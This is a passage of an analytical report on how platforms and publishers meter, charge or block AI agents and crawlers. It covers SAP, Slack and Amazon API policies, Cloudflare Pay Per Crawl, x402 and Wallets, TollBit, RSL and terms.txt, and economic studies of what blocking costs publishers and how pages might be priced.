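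Customers take on more of the risk under these schemes because an agent's bill is as hard to predict as it is on X. With per-seat pricing, a finance director can multiply the seat price by the number of employees.

### Load, security and whose data it is

SAP gives technical reasons for its clause. According to ASUG, the SAP architect Christof Momm said that agents without enough context resort to trial and error, which multiplies their calls. In some products the load grew so sharply that SAP throttled certain customers to protect others on the same system.

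The load problem sounds real, but it supports limiting calls from any source, and SAP's policy already provides for such limits. Under clause 2.2.2, an agent that makes ten calls a day needs an approved route, but a script that makes thousands of documented calls does not.

The security argument is better. Agents often connect with valid credentials, and Momm pointed to recent attacks on the software that connects AI models to other systems. This is a good reason to give every agent its own credentials and keep a log, as the MCP Gateway does. But SAP now lets customers run other vendors' MCP servers at their own risk, so it evidently thinks customers may accept the danger.

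In an article it sponsored on the technology news site VentureBeat, SAP makes a more commercial argument, which is about protecting its own property rather than the customer's. It says an agent that follows a sales order through delivery, billing and the accounts takes in both the customer's data and SAP's model of how a business fits together, which the company has refined over five decades. This argument explains the clause better than load does, since it applies however few calls the agent makes.

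Customers answer that they own the data, and SAP agrees. According to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*, the dispute is about how they can access it. Ownership is of little use to a company that wants its agent to act on today's orders but has no usable way to reach them.

### Slack rations messages

On 29 May 2025 Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns, limited commercial apps that are not listed in its Marketplace to one request a minute when reading messages, with at most 15 messages per request (Slack, 2025). At that rate of 21,600 messages a day, an app would need more than six weeks to copy a million. Slack (2025) said it wanted to stop unvetted apps from taking data out in bulk.

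Apps that customers build for themselves and apps listed in the Marketplace keep the old limits, so the restriction falls on customers who buy an assistant from an unlisted supplier. Slack planned to extend it to existing installations in September 2025, then moved the date to 3 March 2026. Slack's documentation is inconsistent on whether this happened, as its general page about limits still describes those installations as exempt.

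A listing in Slack's Marketplace lifts only some of the restrictions on an app. Dust, which sells AI assistants to companies, told customers in July 2025 that it was working with Slack to get an app listed, but that the Marketplace terms prohibit bulk indexing and company-wide search tools. Slack's API terms also ban using Slack data to train language models, according to *Slack API Terms Update Restricts Data Exports and LLM Usage* (Allen, 2025).

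Slack's Real-time Search API lets an agent search messages when a user asks a question, without storing them on outside servers. This is better for privacy, but the agent depends on Slack's search to find the right message, and its maker can't build one index covering Slack, email and documents. Slack sells its own AI search, which is probably part of the reason it offers access this way.

Salesforce is more open in other areas. In April 2026 it announced Headless 360, which gives outside software access to its data and workflows through APIs and more than 60 new MCP tools, according to Techzine.

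### Amazon's cancelled fee

Amazon planned to charge for its Selling Partner API, which software companies use to manage stock, prices and orders for merchants on its marketplace. The fees would have applied to all kinds of software, not just agents. PPC Land reports that under the plan of 3 November 2025, each developer would have paid $1,400 a year from January 2026, plus a monthly charge from April for requests that read data.

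The first 2.5 million reads a month were free. A developer could then pay $1,000 for 25 million or $10,000 for 250 million. Extra reads cost $0.40 per thousand, ten times the rate within either plan, so an agent that checked stock too often could have quickly become expensive. Merchants who used the API only for their own business would have paid nothing.

Developers objected, and Amazon first postponed the fees, promising new dates in the autumn, then cancelled them on 14 May 2026. Amazon wrote in *Cancellation of Third-Party Developer Selling Partner API (SP-API) Fees* that it would not proceed "at this time", so it could still introduce them later.

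PPC Land attributes the developers' success to how much merchants depend on their software for daily sales. Amazon also had a financial incentive to respond, since it takes a commission on those sales and would lose money if sellers' tools stopped working. SAP's customers depend on their software at least as heavily, but SAP has kept the clause and responded to their complaints with an explanatory FAQ and more approved routes.

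## How does a site charge software for each page?

X and Workday can meter an agent's requests because each request includes a key that they issued to a known customer. A magazine whose pages anyone can read issues no such keys. Its server sends a page when software requests it, and neither side has the other's billing details. To charge for the page, the site has to quote a price, receive the software's acceptance and record the debt before it sends the text.

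The web has long had a status code for requesting payment. A server begins each response with one of these three-digit codes, such as 200 when the page follows or 404 when the server can't find it. Code 402, "Payment Required", dates from the 1990s, but hardly anyone used it for decades. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began a private test of Pay Per Crawl, which uses the code to charge crawlers.

### Four messages and a bill

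Suppose a travel magazine charges one cent a page, and a crawler wants its guide to Lisbon hotels. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) sets out an exchange of four messages, which look roughly like this:

```
GET /lisbon-hotels
signature-agent: "https://bot.example"

HTTP/1.1 402 Payment Required
crawler-price: USD 0.01

GET /lisbon-hotels
signature-agent: "https://bot.example"
crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01

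HTTP/1.1 200 OK
crawler-charged: USD 0.01
```

The crawler first requests the page normally. Cloudflare, which sits between the crawler and the magazine's server, returns the 402 code and the price but none of the text. If the crawler's operator has programmed it to accept that price, the crawler repeats the request and includes the agreed amount. Cloudflare then sends the page and confirms the charge.

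Each request also carries a cryptographic signature, mostly omitted from the example, so that nobody can run up a bill in another crawler's name. Since December 2025 the signature has also had to cover the agreed price, which prevents anyone from altering the price in transit.

A crawler can save a round trip by stating the most it will pay in a `crawler-max-price` header on its first request. If its maximum is two cents and the page costs one, it gets the page at once and owes one cent. If the page costs three cents, Cloudflare returns a 402 response with the price.

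No money moves during the exchange. Cloudflare logs each charge, bills the crawler's operator for the total and passes the earnings on to the site. Operators in the private test pay once at the end of each day by card or bank account, according to Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* (2025). Batching the charges is more or less unavoidable, because the fixed fee on a card payment is many times larger than a one-cent sale. Cloudflare is the seller of record, and both the site and the crawler's operator need an account with it.

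### Quoting a price to software that can't pay

For each crawler, the site's owner chooses whether to allow free access, charge for access, or block it. If the owner charges a crawler whose operator has no billing account, the crawler can't pay and is effectively blocked, but the operator learns that the page is for sale.

This makes it risky to set Googlebot to "charge" unless Google signs up to pay.

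The number of 402 responses is a poor measure of sales. In August 2025, sites on Cloudflare were sending more than a billion of them a day. If each had led to a one-cent sale, publishers would have earned more than $10 million a day, and nothing suggests they earned close to that. Some of those responses probably carried no price. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes a feature that lets any customer on a paid plan add a 402 code and a message to an ordinary block, with an address to write to about a licence.

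In September 2025, Cloudflare said that crawlers ignored 402 responses partly because no standard defined how to write or answer them. Operators could also find it wasteful to request pages from every site just to learn its price. Cloudflare's December 2025 update, *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)*, addressed this with a Discovery API. A crawler that Cloudflare has verified can download the list of domains that charge, so its operator can plan the route and spending before the crawler requests any pages. The update also introduced 11 error codes so that an operator's software can tell why a payment failed and whether to retry.

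At launch, a site could set only one price for the whole domain. The December announcement advertised "custom pricing", but the only pricing change it describes is that an owner can make chosen pages, such as the home page, free while charging for the rest. A few files are free on every site, including robots.txt and the sitemap, which a crawler has to read to find out what it may fetch.

### Paying for answers instead of fetches

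By July 2026, Cloudflare had come to think that sites shouldn't charge by the fetch. Conroy points out in *Making AI search smarter* that a company might crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare estimates that over half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Under per-fetch pricing, a publisher earns money from these wasted crawls but almost nothing from a page that is crawled once and cited often.

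The travel magazine could earn very different amounts by charging per fetch and by charging per answer. If an AI search company fetches the Lisbon guide once and uses it in 5,000 answers, the magazine earns one cent under Pay Per Crawl. At a tenth of a cent per answer, it would earn $5. If the company fetches the guide once a day for a year but never uses it, the magazine earns $3.65 under Pay Per Crawl and would earn nothing from per-answer charges.

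Cloudflare calls the replacement Pay Per Use and describes it as an experiment. Its two named partners are search companies. Ceramic.ai pays publishers that have opted in each time their content appears in its search results. Publishers also get a report on the queries that led to their pages, the passages that appeared, and their average rank. You.com lets an agent buy individual pieces of premium content as needed, with no commitment in advance, which is closer to buying a page than to paying for its use in an answer.

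When payment is based on use, publishers presumably have to rely on Ceramic.ai's own count of what it owes them, a drawback that Conroy doesn't discuss. Cloudflare can count fetches itself because they cross its network, but it doesn't see the answers that Ceramic.ai gives its users.

Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl was still in private beta in August 2026, so reports that the company had dropped per-crawl charging in July were exaggerated. Conroy wrote that Cloudflare was starting to turn Pay Per Crawl into another scheme.

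### What changed on 15 September 2026

A site can only charge for pages that it would otherwise withhold, so Cloudflare's default settings matter as much as its billing. Lee and Becker announced on 1 July 2026 that, from 15 September, new domains would by default admit search crawlers but block training crawlers and agents on any page with advertising. FutureCIO's *Cloudflare unveils new tools and integrations to help companies adapt* (2026) adds that the same rules would apply to existing free customers who had not changed their settings.

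Cloudflare then softened the plan twice. In August it decided to ask new customers whether their site earns money from advertising and to add no restrictions for those who said no, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*. In September it dropped the Googlebot block. The fullest description of what took effect is *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*, by the web agency Blaze Commerce. A web agency isn't an ideal source, but the article agrees with what Cloudflare and Rijo report, and it uses the dashboard's wording from November.

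| Site and visitor | Plan of 1 July | In force since 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| New site with ads, search crawlers | Admit | Admit |
| New site with ads, training crawlers | Block on pages with ads, including Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot | Block training-only crawlers; admit those three and ask them not to train |
| New site with ads, agents | Block on pages with ads | Block on pages with ads |
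| New site without ads | No pages to block | Admit all |
| Existing free site whose owner did nothing | Adopt the new defaults | Carry over the old choice |

The default restriction on agents therefore remains only for new sites whose owners choose the preset for ad-funded sites. Training-only crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, face a stricter rule on those sites than the July plan proposed, because the "Disallow AI Training" setting bars them from the whole domain, not just the pages with ads.

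Some existing sites also began to block agents. Lee and Becker describe Cloudflare's old "Block AI bots" switch as a block on training crawlers, but Blaze Commerce reports that sites with the switch on now also block agents on pages with ads. An owner who turned it on to stop AI companies from training on a blog may now also be blocking ChatGPT when a reader asks it to open a post, without having decided to. Sites with the switch off still admit both crawlers and agents.

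Google, Apple and Microsoft kept their access through a new label, "Accountable". In August, Cloudflare had set four conditions for crawlers that combine search and training. The operator must respect a no-training request in robots.txt and let sites opt out of AI summaries. It must show owners which of their pages were available for training, along with figures on their search results. It must show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ranking. PPC Land noted at the time that no major operator gave owners a page-by-page report on training.

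All three companies had the label within four weeks. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs, but Cloudflare seems to have accepted Microsoft's promise in place of the first condition. This was probably practical, since few site owners would have wanted Bing blocked, but it suggests that the conditions are negotiable for companies that send visitors to sites.

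The default block on ad pages also prevents a site from charging the agents it stops, because Cloudflare applies its security rules and bot blocks before it checks the price. A blocked agent never receives a quote, even if its user would pay a cent. To charge these agents, the owner has to replace the block with a price.

### Giving an agent a budget

Pay Per Crawl suits a company that fetches millions of pages and can settle one bill a day. It works poorly for a personal agent, which may need three pages from three sites it has never visited. Cloudflare anticipated such agents in its 2025 launch post, which imagined a user giving a research agent money to buy the best sources on a medical or legal question.

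Cloudflare has since chosen x402, an open protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase wrote, as its payment method for agents. A payment begins as in Pay Per Crawl, with the agent requesting a page and the server returning a 402 response that gives the amount and whom to pay. Unlike in Pay Per Crawl, the agent's second request includes the payment authorization itself. A company called a facilitator checks the authorization and moves the money, and the server delivers the page. The agent needs funds but no account, subscription or API key with the seller.

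So far, agents usually pay in stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep each one worth one dollar. Cloudflare has proposed a version of x402 payment in which the agent signs a promise to pay and settles later by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. This would let the open protocol support daily billing, as Pay Per Crawl does. x402 is now hosted by a Linux Foundation body whose members include Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*.

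Cloudflare already offers developers example code that charges an agent one cent to square a number and adds two numbers for free. The developer chooses whether the agent asks its user before each payment or pays automatically. Asking is safer, but approving every one-cent purchase could take the user as much effort as doing the reading.

Cloudflare Wallets, announced on 4 August 2026, is meant to let agents spend money within limits their owners set. Papper explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that a person or company puts money into an Account Wallet, then creates Virtual Wallets that agents spend from. The owner can set an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum size for each payment. In Papper's example, a company gives every employee $100 a week for AI use, and anyone who needs more asks a person to approve it. An agent with a $10 allowance could buy a thousand one-cent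 pages and could waste at most $10.

According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), these limits apply to individual payments and not to sequences of them. An allowance still caps the total loss, but no wallet setting would stop an agent from buying near-identical reviews of the same hotel from ten approved sites, so whoever builds the agent has to prevent that.

As of December 2026, ordinary customers can't spend from a Cloudflare Wallet, as far as published sources show. On the day of the announcement they could only claim a handle, which is an account name, and InfoQ reported complaints that people were already squatting on names. According to Cloudflare's documentation, last updated on 19 August (Cloudflare, 2026), a handle cannot send, receive or hold money, and reserving one does not guarantee a wallet later.

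The selling side is slightly further along. On 1 July, Cloudflare opened a waiting list for its Monetization Gateway, which lets customers charge any software for pages, datasets, APIs or MCP tools. At the end of September, the gateway moved to a closed test for a small invited group of eligible buyers and sellers in the United States, with buyers paying in the stablecoin USDC (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*). Other customers can install Cloudflare's ready-made x402 program, which charges bots and lets people read for free.

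Cloudflare collects and distributes the money for Pay Per Crawl, but under the Gateway, stablecoins go straight from the buyer's wallet to the seller's. This is faster, but it leaves the seller without a customer record. Search Engine Journal observes that when an agent tries a paid API without signing up, the seller may never learn which company was evaluating it. The seller also can't easily offer free trials, because one person can run dozens of agents.

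### What each scheme can enforce

Cloudflare's main schemes work only for sites that route their traffic through Cloudflare. Other sites have several alternatives, which differ most in what happens to software that doesn't pay.

A publisher using TollBit sets prices, and its server or content delivery network redirects AI bots to a separate gateway, where an AI company with an account can buy the page. This works only if the site recognizes the bot, so software that passes for a person avoids the charge.

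Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025 with backing from Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers, is a standard for stating licence terms. A site adds a line to its robots.txt that points to a licence file, which can ask for attribution, a subscription, or payment per crawl or per use in an answer. Software can read these terms automatically, which robots.txt alone didn't allow, but the file doesn't block anyone. To enforce the terms, a publisher needs a content delivery network to refuse visitors without a licence, or it has to sue. RSL's organisers hope to negotiate for many publishers at once, as royalty societies do for songwriters.

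The newest proposal, *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), tries to put both the terms and their enforcement on the publisher's own server. The September preprint, by an independent researcher, describes a file that sets a rule for each part of a site and each purpose of access. In the sample file, a search crawler reads articles for free, a training crawler pays $0.002 per request, and an agent pays one cent for a premium page. The site does not sell premium pages for training at any price.

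A visitor signs each request and declares its purpose. The server checks the signature, the terms and any payment voucher, then sends the page with a signed receipt. An agent can also carry a token showing that it acts for a subscriber, without identifying the subscriber. A newspaper could use the token to let a subscriber's agent through its paywall, which none of the other schemes handles well.

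Chowdhury built a working version and timed it. Checking the visitor's identity added 0.20 milliseconds to a request, and a complete paid request with a voucher and a receipt added 0.65. Nobody would notice either delay, since a web page typically takes hundreds of milliseconds to load. The load on the server is more of a concern. The test machine handled about 15,900 plain requests a second but only about 1,400 paid ones, though that is still plenty for most sites.

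These figures come from a single processor that ran both the server and the program sending it requests, with no network or encryption between them. Nobody has yet tried terms.txt on real traffic.

The scheme's bigger weakness is that nothing forces a visitor to sign. People's browsers don't sign their requests, so the sample file serves articles to any unsigned visitor. A training crawler that reads a million articles would owe $2,000 if it signed its requests and nothing if it didn't. Chowdhury concedes that the scheme can't stop unsigned scraping, but replies that only signed visitors can reach paid content or use a subscriber's token, and that sites can require signatures on valuable pages. That works for a premium archive, where readers have to log in anyway. For open pages, the site still needs some way to tell software from people, which is the service Cloudflare and its competitors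 sell.

Chowdhury argues that every scheme that enforces access today ties the site to an intermediary. x402 looks like a partial exception, since any web server can use it to demand payment and withhold the page until the payment arrives. But a server that demands payment from everyone also puts its human readers behind a paywall.

| Scheme | What stops software that won't pay | How the money moves |
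|---|---|---|
| Pay Per Crawl | Cloudflare withholds the page | Cloudflare bills the crawler's operator and pays the site |
| x402 | The seller's server, or an intermediary, withholds the page | The buyer pays the seller, usually in stablecoins |
| TollBit | The site diverts bots it recognizes to a paid gateway | The AI company pays through TollBit |
| RSL | Nothing, unless a network or a court enforces the terms | The licence names the terms, and the parties arrange payment |
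| terms.txt | The site's server, on pages that require a signature | The buyer presents a voucher from a settlement service |

None of these schemes controls what happens to a page after delivery. A crawler can pay the search price, declare that it is building an index, and use the text for training. Chowdhury points out that a signature proves who made a declaration but not that the declaration is true, so the publisher has to rely on its contract with the company and on auditing the company's behaviour. Receipts would make the audit easier because they record what each company fetched and what it promised.

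### Who has paid, and how much

There is little public evidence that much money has been paid. Cloudflare's launch posts for Pay Per Crawl and Pay Per Use give no total for payments to publishers. The only AI companies they name as partners are Ceramic.ai and You.com, both much smaller than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Conroy describes how publishers can earn money from these two companies but gives no rates. In August, Search Engine Journal found no published price for the Monetization Gateway and no AI company named as a paying customer.

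x402 has a count of payments but no sum. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in August that more than 160 million small agent payments had already gone through "the payment system". Since Cloudflare's own wallets couldn't spend at that point, the figure almost certainly refers to x402 as a whole. It would include payments for APIs, data and computing as well as web pages, and possibly many tests. At an average of one cent, which is a guess, 160 million payments would come to $1.6 million across all sellers. TollBit's best-known figures concern how many bots visit and how often they disobey, not what publishers earn.

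AI companies rarely pay for pages one at a time, probably because they don't need to for most pages. They can often find the same facts on a site that doesn't charge, and they can negotiate a licence for the whole archive of a publisher whose content they can't replace. The lack of a common standard no longer explains this very well, because for a year operators have had Cloudflare's specification, an open protocol backed by the card networks, and a downloadable list of sites that charge.

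Small publishers are left out, although Pay Per Crawl was meant to help them in particular. According to its launch post, a one-off deal requires knowing the right person at an AI company and is out of reach for a site without size or bargaining power. A price header lets such a site charge without negotiating, but the site still needs an AI company willing to pay.

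## What should a page cost, and does blocking pay?

A site that can charge crawlers for its pages can also admit them for free or block them, and each choice has a drawback.

A site that admits an AI crawler without charge earns nothing from the fetch and pays to serve it. TechRadar's *Meta's AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests* lists bandwidth, logging and delivery fees among the costs. DataDome, which sells bot management, counted the 9 billion requests, which brought no visitors in return. But admitting crawlers keeps the site in AI answers, with whatever visitors and recognition that brings.

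A site that blocks AI crawlers gives up the visitors they send in exchange for lower server costs and perhaps a better position to negotiate a licence. A site that charges can lose the same visitors, since charging shuts out every crawler whose operator won't pay.

Some large publishers now decide separately whether to admit each AI crawler. The Atlantic scores crawlers by the readers they send back and admits only those that send enough, according to Digiday's *Inside The Atlantic's AI bot blocking strategy*. One blocked crawler tried to fetch its pages 564,000 times in a week. The Atlantic admits OpenAI's crawlers because the two companies have a licensing deal. By June 2026 Reuters and Time were blocking every AI bot they had not approved. Reuters said it was getting too little back for what it provided (Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*).

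### The share that must pay

Suppose a site starts charging crawlers that it used to admit. It earns the price of a page on each request that someone pays for, and it loses the revenue from visitors who no longer come. It breaks even when the two are equal:

share of requests that must pay = (visits lost × revenue per visit) ÷ (price per page × crawl requests)

Suppose a hypothetical site gets 100,000 crawl requests a month and charges $0.02 for each, so it could earn at most $2,000. If charging reduces its traffic by 2,000 visits, each worth $0.02 in advertising, the site loses $40. It breaks even if crawlers pay for 2% of requests.

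The 2% is low because the site gets 50 crawl requests for each visit it stands to lose. When a page and a visit are worth the same, the formula reduces to visits lost per request, the inverse of the crawl-to-refer ratio. The October ratios from Cloudflare's data therefore give a rough threshold for each company, if the site loses exactly the visits that the company sends.

| Company | Pages fetched per visitor sent | Visitors per 100,000 requests | Break-even share |
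|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 782 | 128 | 0.1% |
| Anthropic | 484 | 207 | 0.2% |
| Google | 3.8 | 26,316 | 26% |

The ratios miss many clicks, especially from ChatGPT, so the first two thresholds are too low. They could be ten times higher and still look easy to reach.

A share of requests is a slightly misleading target, though, because a few companies do most of the crawling and each makes one decision for all its requests. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah, 2026) examines the logs of HardwareLuxx, a German technology site, where five AI crawlers made about 702,000 requests in 30 days. Huawei's PetalBot made two-thirds of them, OpenAI's two bots 30%, and Anthropic's ClaudeBot just under 2%. With that mix, the invented site would reach fifteen times its threshold if only OpenAI paid, and would narrowly miss it if only Anthropic did.

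For a single company, the threshold makes more sense as a probability. Charging Google is worthwhile if the chance that Google pays is above about 21%. This is a little below the 26% in the table because Google would presumably keep sending visitors if it paid.

A site can set its own price, but an AI company that finds it too high can hire a scraping service to get past the site's defences. According to TollBit (2026), such services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or 2.25 cents a page. TollBit sells the paid alternative, so it has no reason to understate that figure. A site that charges much more than two cents for an ordinary page gives AI companies a reason to scrape it. At $0.002, the training price in the sample terms.txt file, the invented site would need payment for 20% of requests.

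Companies that pay would also fetch less. According to Conroy, over half of well-behaved crawling refetches pages that haven't changed. If paying companies stopped doing this, the threshold would double.

The number of lost visits matters most and is the hardest to know. If the hypothetical site had a million visits a month, a 7% drop would mean 70,000 fewer visits, worth $1,400. At two cents a page, the site would need payment for 70% of requests to make up that loss.

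### What happened to news sites that blocked

The estimate that blocking AI crawlers reduced news publishers' traffic by 7% comes from a working paper by Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers Business School and Ron Berman of the Wharton School. PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers cost news publishers 7% of traffic, study finds* (2026) covers the paper's April 2026 version. Zhao and Berman studied 30 large newspaper sites between November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and May 2024, when Google began putting AI summaries in its search results. Twenty-four of the sites blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt during that time.

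Zhao and Berman compared traffic at each blocking site with traffic at sites that had not yet blocked or never did, from 12 weeks before the block to six weeks after it. If a blocker's traffic fell by 10% while the others' fell by 3%, the estimated effect of the block would be a drop of roughly 7%. The comparison makes sense only if traffic in the two groups had followed similar trends before the block, and it had.

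| Source of traffic figures | Estimated effect on weekly visits | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

Comscore is the best guide to human traffic because it records what a panel of American households browses on desktop computers, so a fall there can't just be the loss of bot traffic. But Comscore's interval includes zero, as does Semrush's. The agreement between the three sources is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all measure the same 30 newspapers and the same blocks. Anything odd about those newspapers would show up in all three.

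The loss seems to fall on the largest sites. In the Semrush data, the top 50 news publishers lost 6.7%, those ranked 51 to 100 lost 3.4%, and those ranked 101 to 500 gained 1.7%. Only the first figure is weakly significant. The interval for the smallest group runs from a 9% loss to a 14% gain, so a small publisher learns almost nothing from it. The estimates stay negative over a longer period, but after about 20 weeks they are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

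The headline figure has also changed a lot. The version PPC Land covered in January 2026 put the loss at 23% of monthly visits. PPC Land attributes the difference to updated methods and a switch from monthly to weekly measurement. That switch shouldn't by itself shrink a steady percentage loss by two-thirds, so the updated methods probably explain most of the difference. The estimate still shows a loss, but its size could easily change again.

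Zhao and Berman's preferred explanation is that blocked publishers appear less often in AI answers, so fewer people think of visiting them directly. They consider lost clicks from those answers less important, since AI products sent few visitors before May 2024. But six weeks seems very short for an effect on brand recognition. A model trained before the block could still mention the publisher, and far fewer people got their news from chatbots in 2023 than do now.

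It's also unclear whether blocking kept publishers out of AI answers. BuzzStream, a marketing software company, found that 70.6% of top news sites that blocked ChatGPT's live retrieval bot still appeared in the company's AI citation data. TollBit found that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 bypassed robots.txt rules, according to Digiday.

Zhao and Berman ran sensible checks. They assigned publishers random or fake blocking dates and found no comparable fall, and 19 of the 24 blockers changed nothing else in robots.txt when they blocked. These checks don't rule out changes that robots.txt wouldn't show, such as a stricter paywall. A loss of a few per cent for large publishers is plausible, but that estimate is based on robots.txt requests made in 2023, which crawlers could ignore. A block that a content delivery network enforces in 2026, when many more people ask chatbots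 for news, could cause a larger loss.

### Charging more for some articles

HardwareLuxx publishes both long hardware reviews and short product announcements, which are probably not worth the same to an AI company. Archer and colleagues built a pricing program, the LM Tree, to find which articles can be sold at a higher price. Its only feedback is whether a simulated buyer accepted or refused each offer.

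1. The program starts with two groups, reviews and news, and offers articles in each group at a range of prices.
2. It separates articles that sold at high prices from articles that sold at low ones.
3. A language model reads samples of both and proposes a feature that tells them apart, such as a mention of a high-end graphics card.
4. A language model then checks every article in the group for that feature, and the program splits the group in two.
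5. The program tests prices again in each half. It keeps the split only if the best prices differ, and may then split the halves further.

Once the program has finished, setting the price of a page takes only a lookup.

The program learned its prices on 7,210 of the 8,939 articles and then applied them to the other 1,729, with nine simulated buyers for each article.

| Pricing policy | Prices | Test revenue | Gain |
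|---|---|---|---|
| One price | 5.5 cents | $160 | |
| By format | News 2.8 cents, reviews 26.3 cents | $179 | 12% |
| By the site's eight editorial categories | 2.8 to 26.3 cents | $189 | 18% |
| LM Tree | News 1.9 or 2.3 cents, reviews 8.1 or 14.8 cents | $264 | 65% |

The study's weak point is its assumption about buyers. HardwareLuxx doesn't charge crawlers, so there was no sales data to show what AI companies will pay. Archer and colleagues assumed that a buyer would pay $0.004 for each AI crawler view of an article recorded in the site's logs. They chose that rate so that the median article would be worth two cents. Halving it would halve every price and leave the 65% unchanged, so a site can't use the study to work out what a page should cost.

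The assumption also creates the differences in value that the program then finds. Under it, an article that crawlers viewed 50 times is worth 20 cents a fetch, and one that they viewed five times is worth two cents. But frequent crawling might only mean that a company would buy the page more often at the same price. The popular article would then earn ten times as much under a flat two-cent price, and the site would have much less to gain from a pricing program. Archer and colleagues argue that crawlers most often visit pages that are useful to them, which is reasonable, but some of those visits are probably scheduled repeat checks.

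Part of the 65% may come from a better search for prices rather than from reading the articles. Both of the LM Tree's review prices are well below the format policy's 26.3 cents, and both of its news prices are below 2.8 cents. The best price for a mixed group should normally lie between the best prices for its two halves. So the format policy's prices were probably not the best ones, and the LM Tree could improve on them because it tests prices again after each split.

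If the gain were real, it would cut the hypothetical site's threshold from 2% to about 1.2%. That would help, but whether any crawler pays at all matters much more.

A site could also charge OpenAI's training and search crawlers differently, an option that doesn't depend on the assumed prices. In the logs, the training crawler sent 85% of its requests to short news items, while the search crawler sent 73% to long reviews. Archer and colleagues leave separate pricing for future work.

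### Why one site's block may change nothing

An AI company that can't fetch a page can usually look for the same information elsewhere. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it would succeed, using 1,974 questions that people had asked a search engine about the war between Iran and the United States. Many of the researchers work at Microsoft, which runs its own marketplace for publishers' content. They broke the news coverage into single facts and pieces of commentary, and found that, on average, 22.4 publishers carried each news fact that the AI answers cited.

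A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers alone will rarely keep a major news story out of AI answers, because other sites carry the same facts. Suppose 22 sites carry a fact and each has a 75% chance of blocking, independently of the others. The chance that all 22 block is about 0.2%. Even if each had a 90% chance of blocking, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one was open. Real sites don't decide independently, and a council meeting gets far less coverage than a war, so for many stories an AI company would have fewer places to look.

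A publisher can easily overestimate its bargaining position. Among the few sources that the search engine retrieved for a single question, 86.2% of the cited items were available from only one publisher. Across the whole collection, only 27.2% were, so an answer that cites one newspaper for a fact could usually have cited another.

Sites with the same information also undercut each other. An AI company buys from the cheapest, and if one site is free, it pays none of them. The sites would do better if they all ended free access together, but each has a reason to stay open, because the last open site would get the citations the others gave up.

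The publisher that did the original reporting gains little from having been first, since other outlets can repeat the fact within minutes. Mobius and colleagues suggest that AI companies pay for each fact they use, with a rule for dividing the money among publishers. Established outlets with their own reporters, which were 10% of the publishers in the data, would get 42% of the money if everyone who carried a fact shared equally, and 46% to 50% if the first to publish took it all. A third rule, which works much like bargaining without any rule, pays publishers according to how indispensable they are. Mobius and colleagues trust it least, because a publisher can lose its whole payment when one more outlet carries the fact.

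The chief executive of one small media company told Digiday anonymously, "I would define us as a free rider", because the company was too small to sue OpenAI. It hopes to benefit from whatever larger publishers, Cloudflare and TollBit achieve. Le Monde, with 665,000 digital subscribers, is in a much better position to block crawlers and insist on a licence, according to Digiday's *Le Monde blocked the bots*.

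### Who can afford to close

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, offers a simple model of why publishers like Le Monde close first. An open site earns money from search visitors, minus the fraction that AI answers keep for themselves. A closed site earns less per unit of quality, from subscriptions, licences and people who come directly, and also pays a fixed cost for closing. With *e* for the fraction that AI answers keep, *r* for revenue from visitors, *w* for revenue from the alternatives and *k* for the fixed cost, a site of quality *q* (between 0 and 1) closes when

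*q* × (*w* − *r* × (1 − *e*)) > *k*

Suppose *r* is 1, *w* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.1 (also invented values). No site closes until AI answers keep 60% of the value, because below that the fixed cost outweighs the benefit even for the best site. At 70%, every site with a quality above 0.5 closes, and at 80%, every site above one-third does. Better sites close first because they earn more from subscribers, while the cost of closing is the same for every site.

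This result assumes that better sites have better alternatives, which is true of Le Monde but not of every good site. A careful hobbyist's guide to old cameras, for example, may have no subscribers. The available figures loosely fit the model. Peyronnet cites earlier research that found that about 25% of the top thousand sites restrict AI crawlers, compared with 10% of the top million.

The model does not account for substitutes. If the best sites block access but others carry the same facts, AI answers may hardly get worse. According to another study that Peyronnet cites, this is roughly what happens with general knowledge, but answers on specialised subjects do get worse when the major publishers in those subjects opt out.

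So a site's bargaining power comes mainly from content that other sites don't have. HardwareLuxx probably gets more of it from its own benchmark tests than from its product announcements, which many sites carry. In the war coverage that Mobius and colleagues studied, commentary was duplicated less than news facts. Reddit's conversations are hard to find elsewhere, which helped it sell licences.

Some publishers may be making their content harder to copy. Zhao and Berman found that interactive elements on large news sites grew 68% relative to retail sites after ChatGPT's launch, while the parts of a page that hold article text shrank by 31%. An interactive election map, for example, is harder for an AI company to reproduce than a paragraph of results.

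The Lisbon hotel's list of free rooms for Friday is even scarcer. A travel magazine's guide to the city competes with hundreds of others, but only the hotel and the booking sites it supplies know which rooms are free. The hotel could probably charge agents to see the list, but it has little reason to, because it earns far more from one booking than from thousands of two-cent fetches.

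## What do licensing deals buy, and who gets them?

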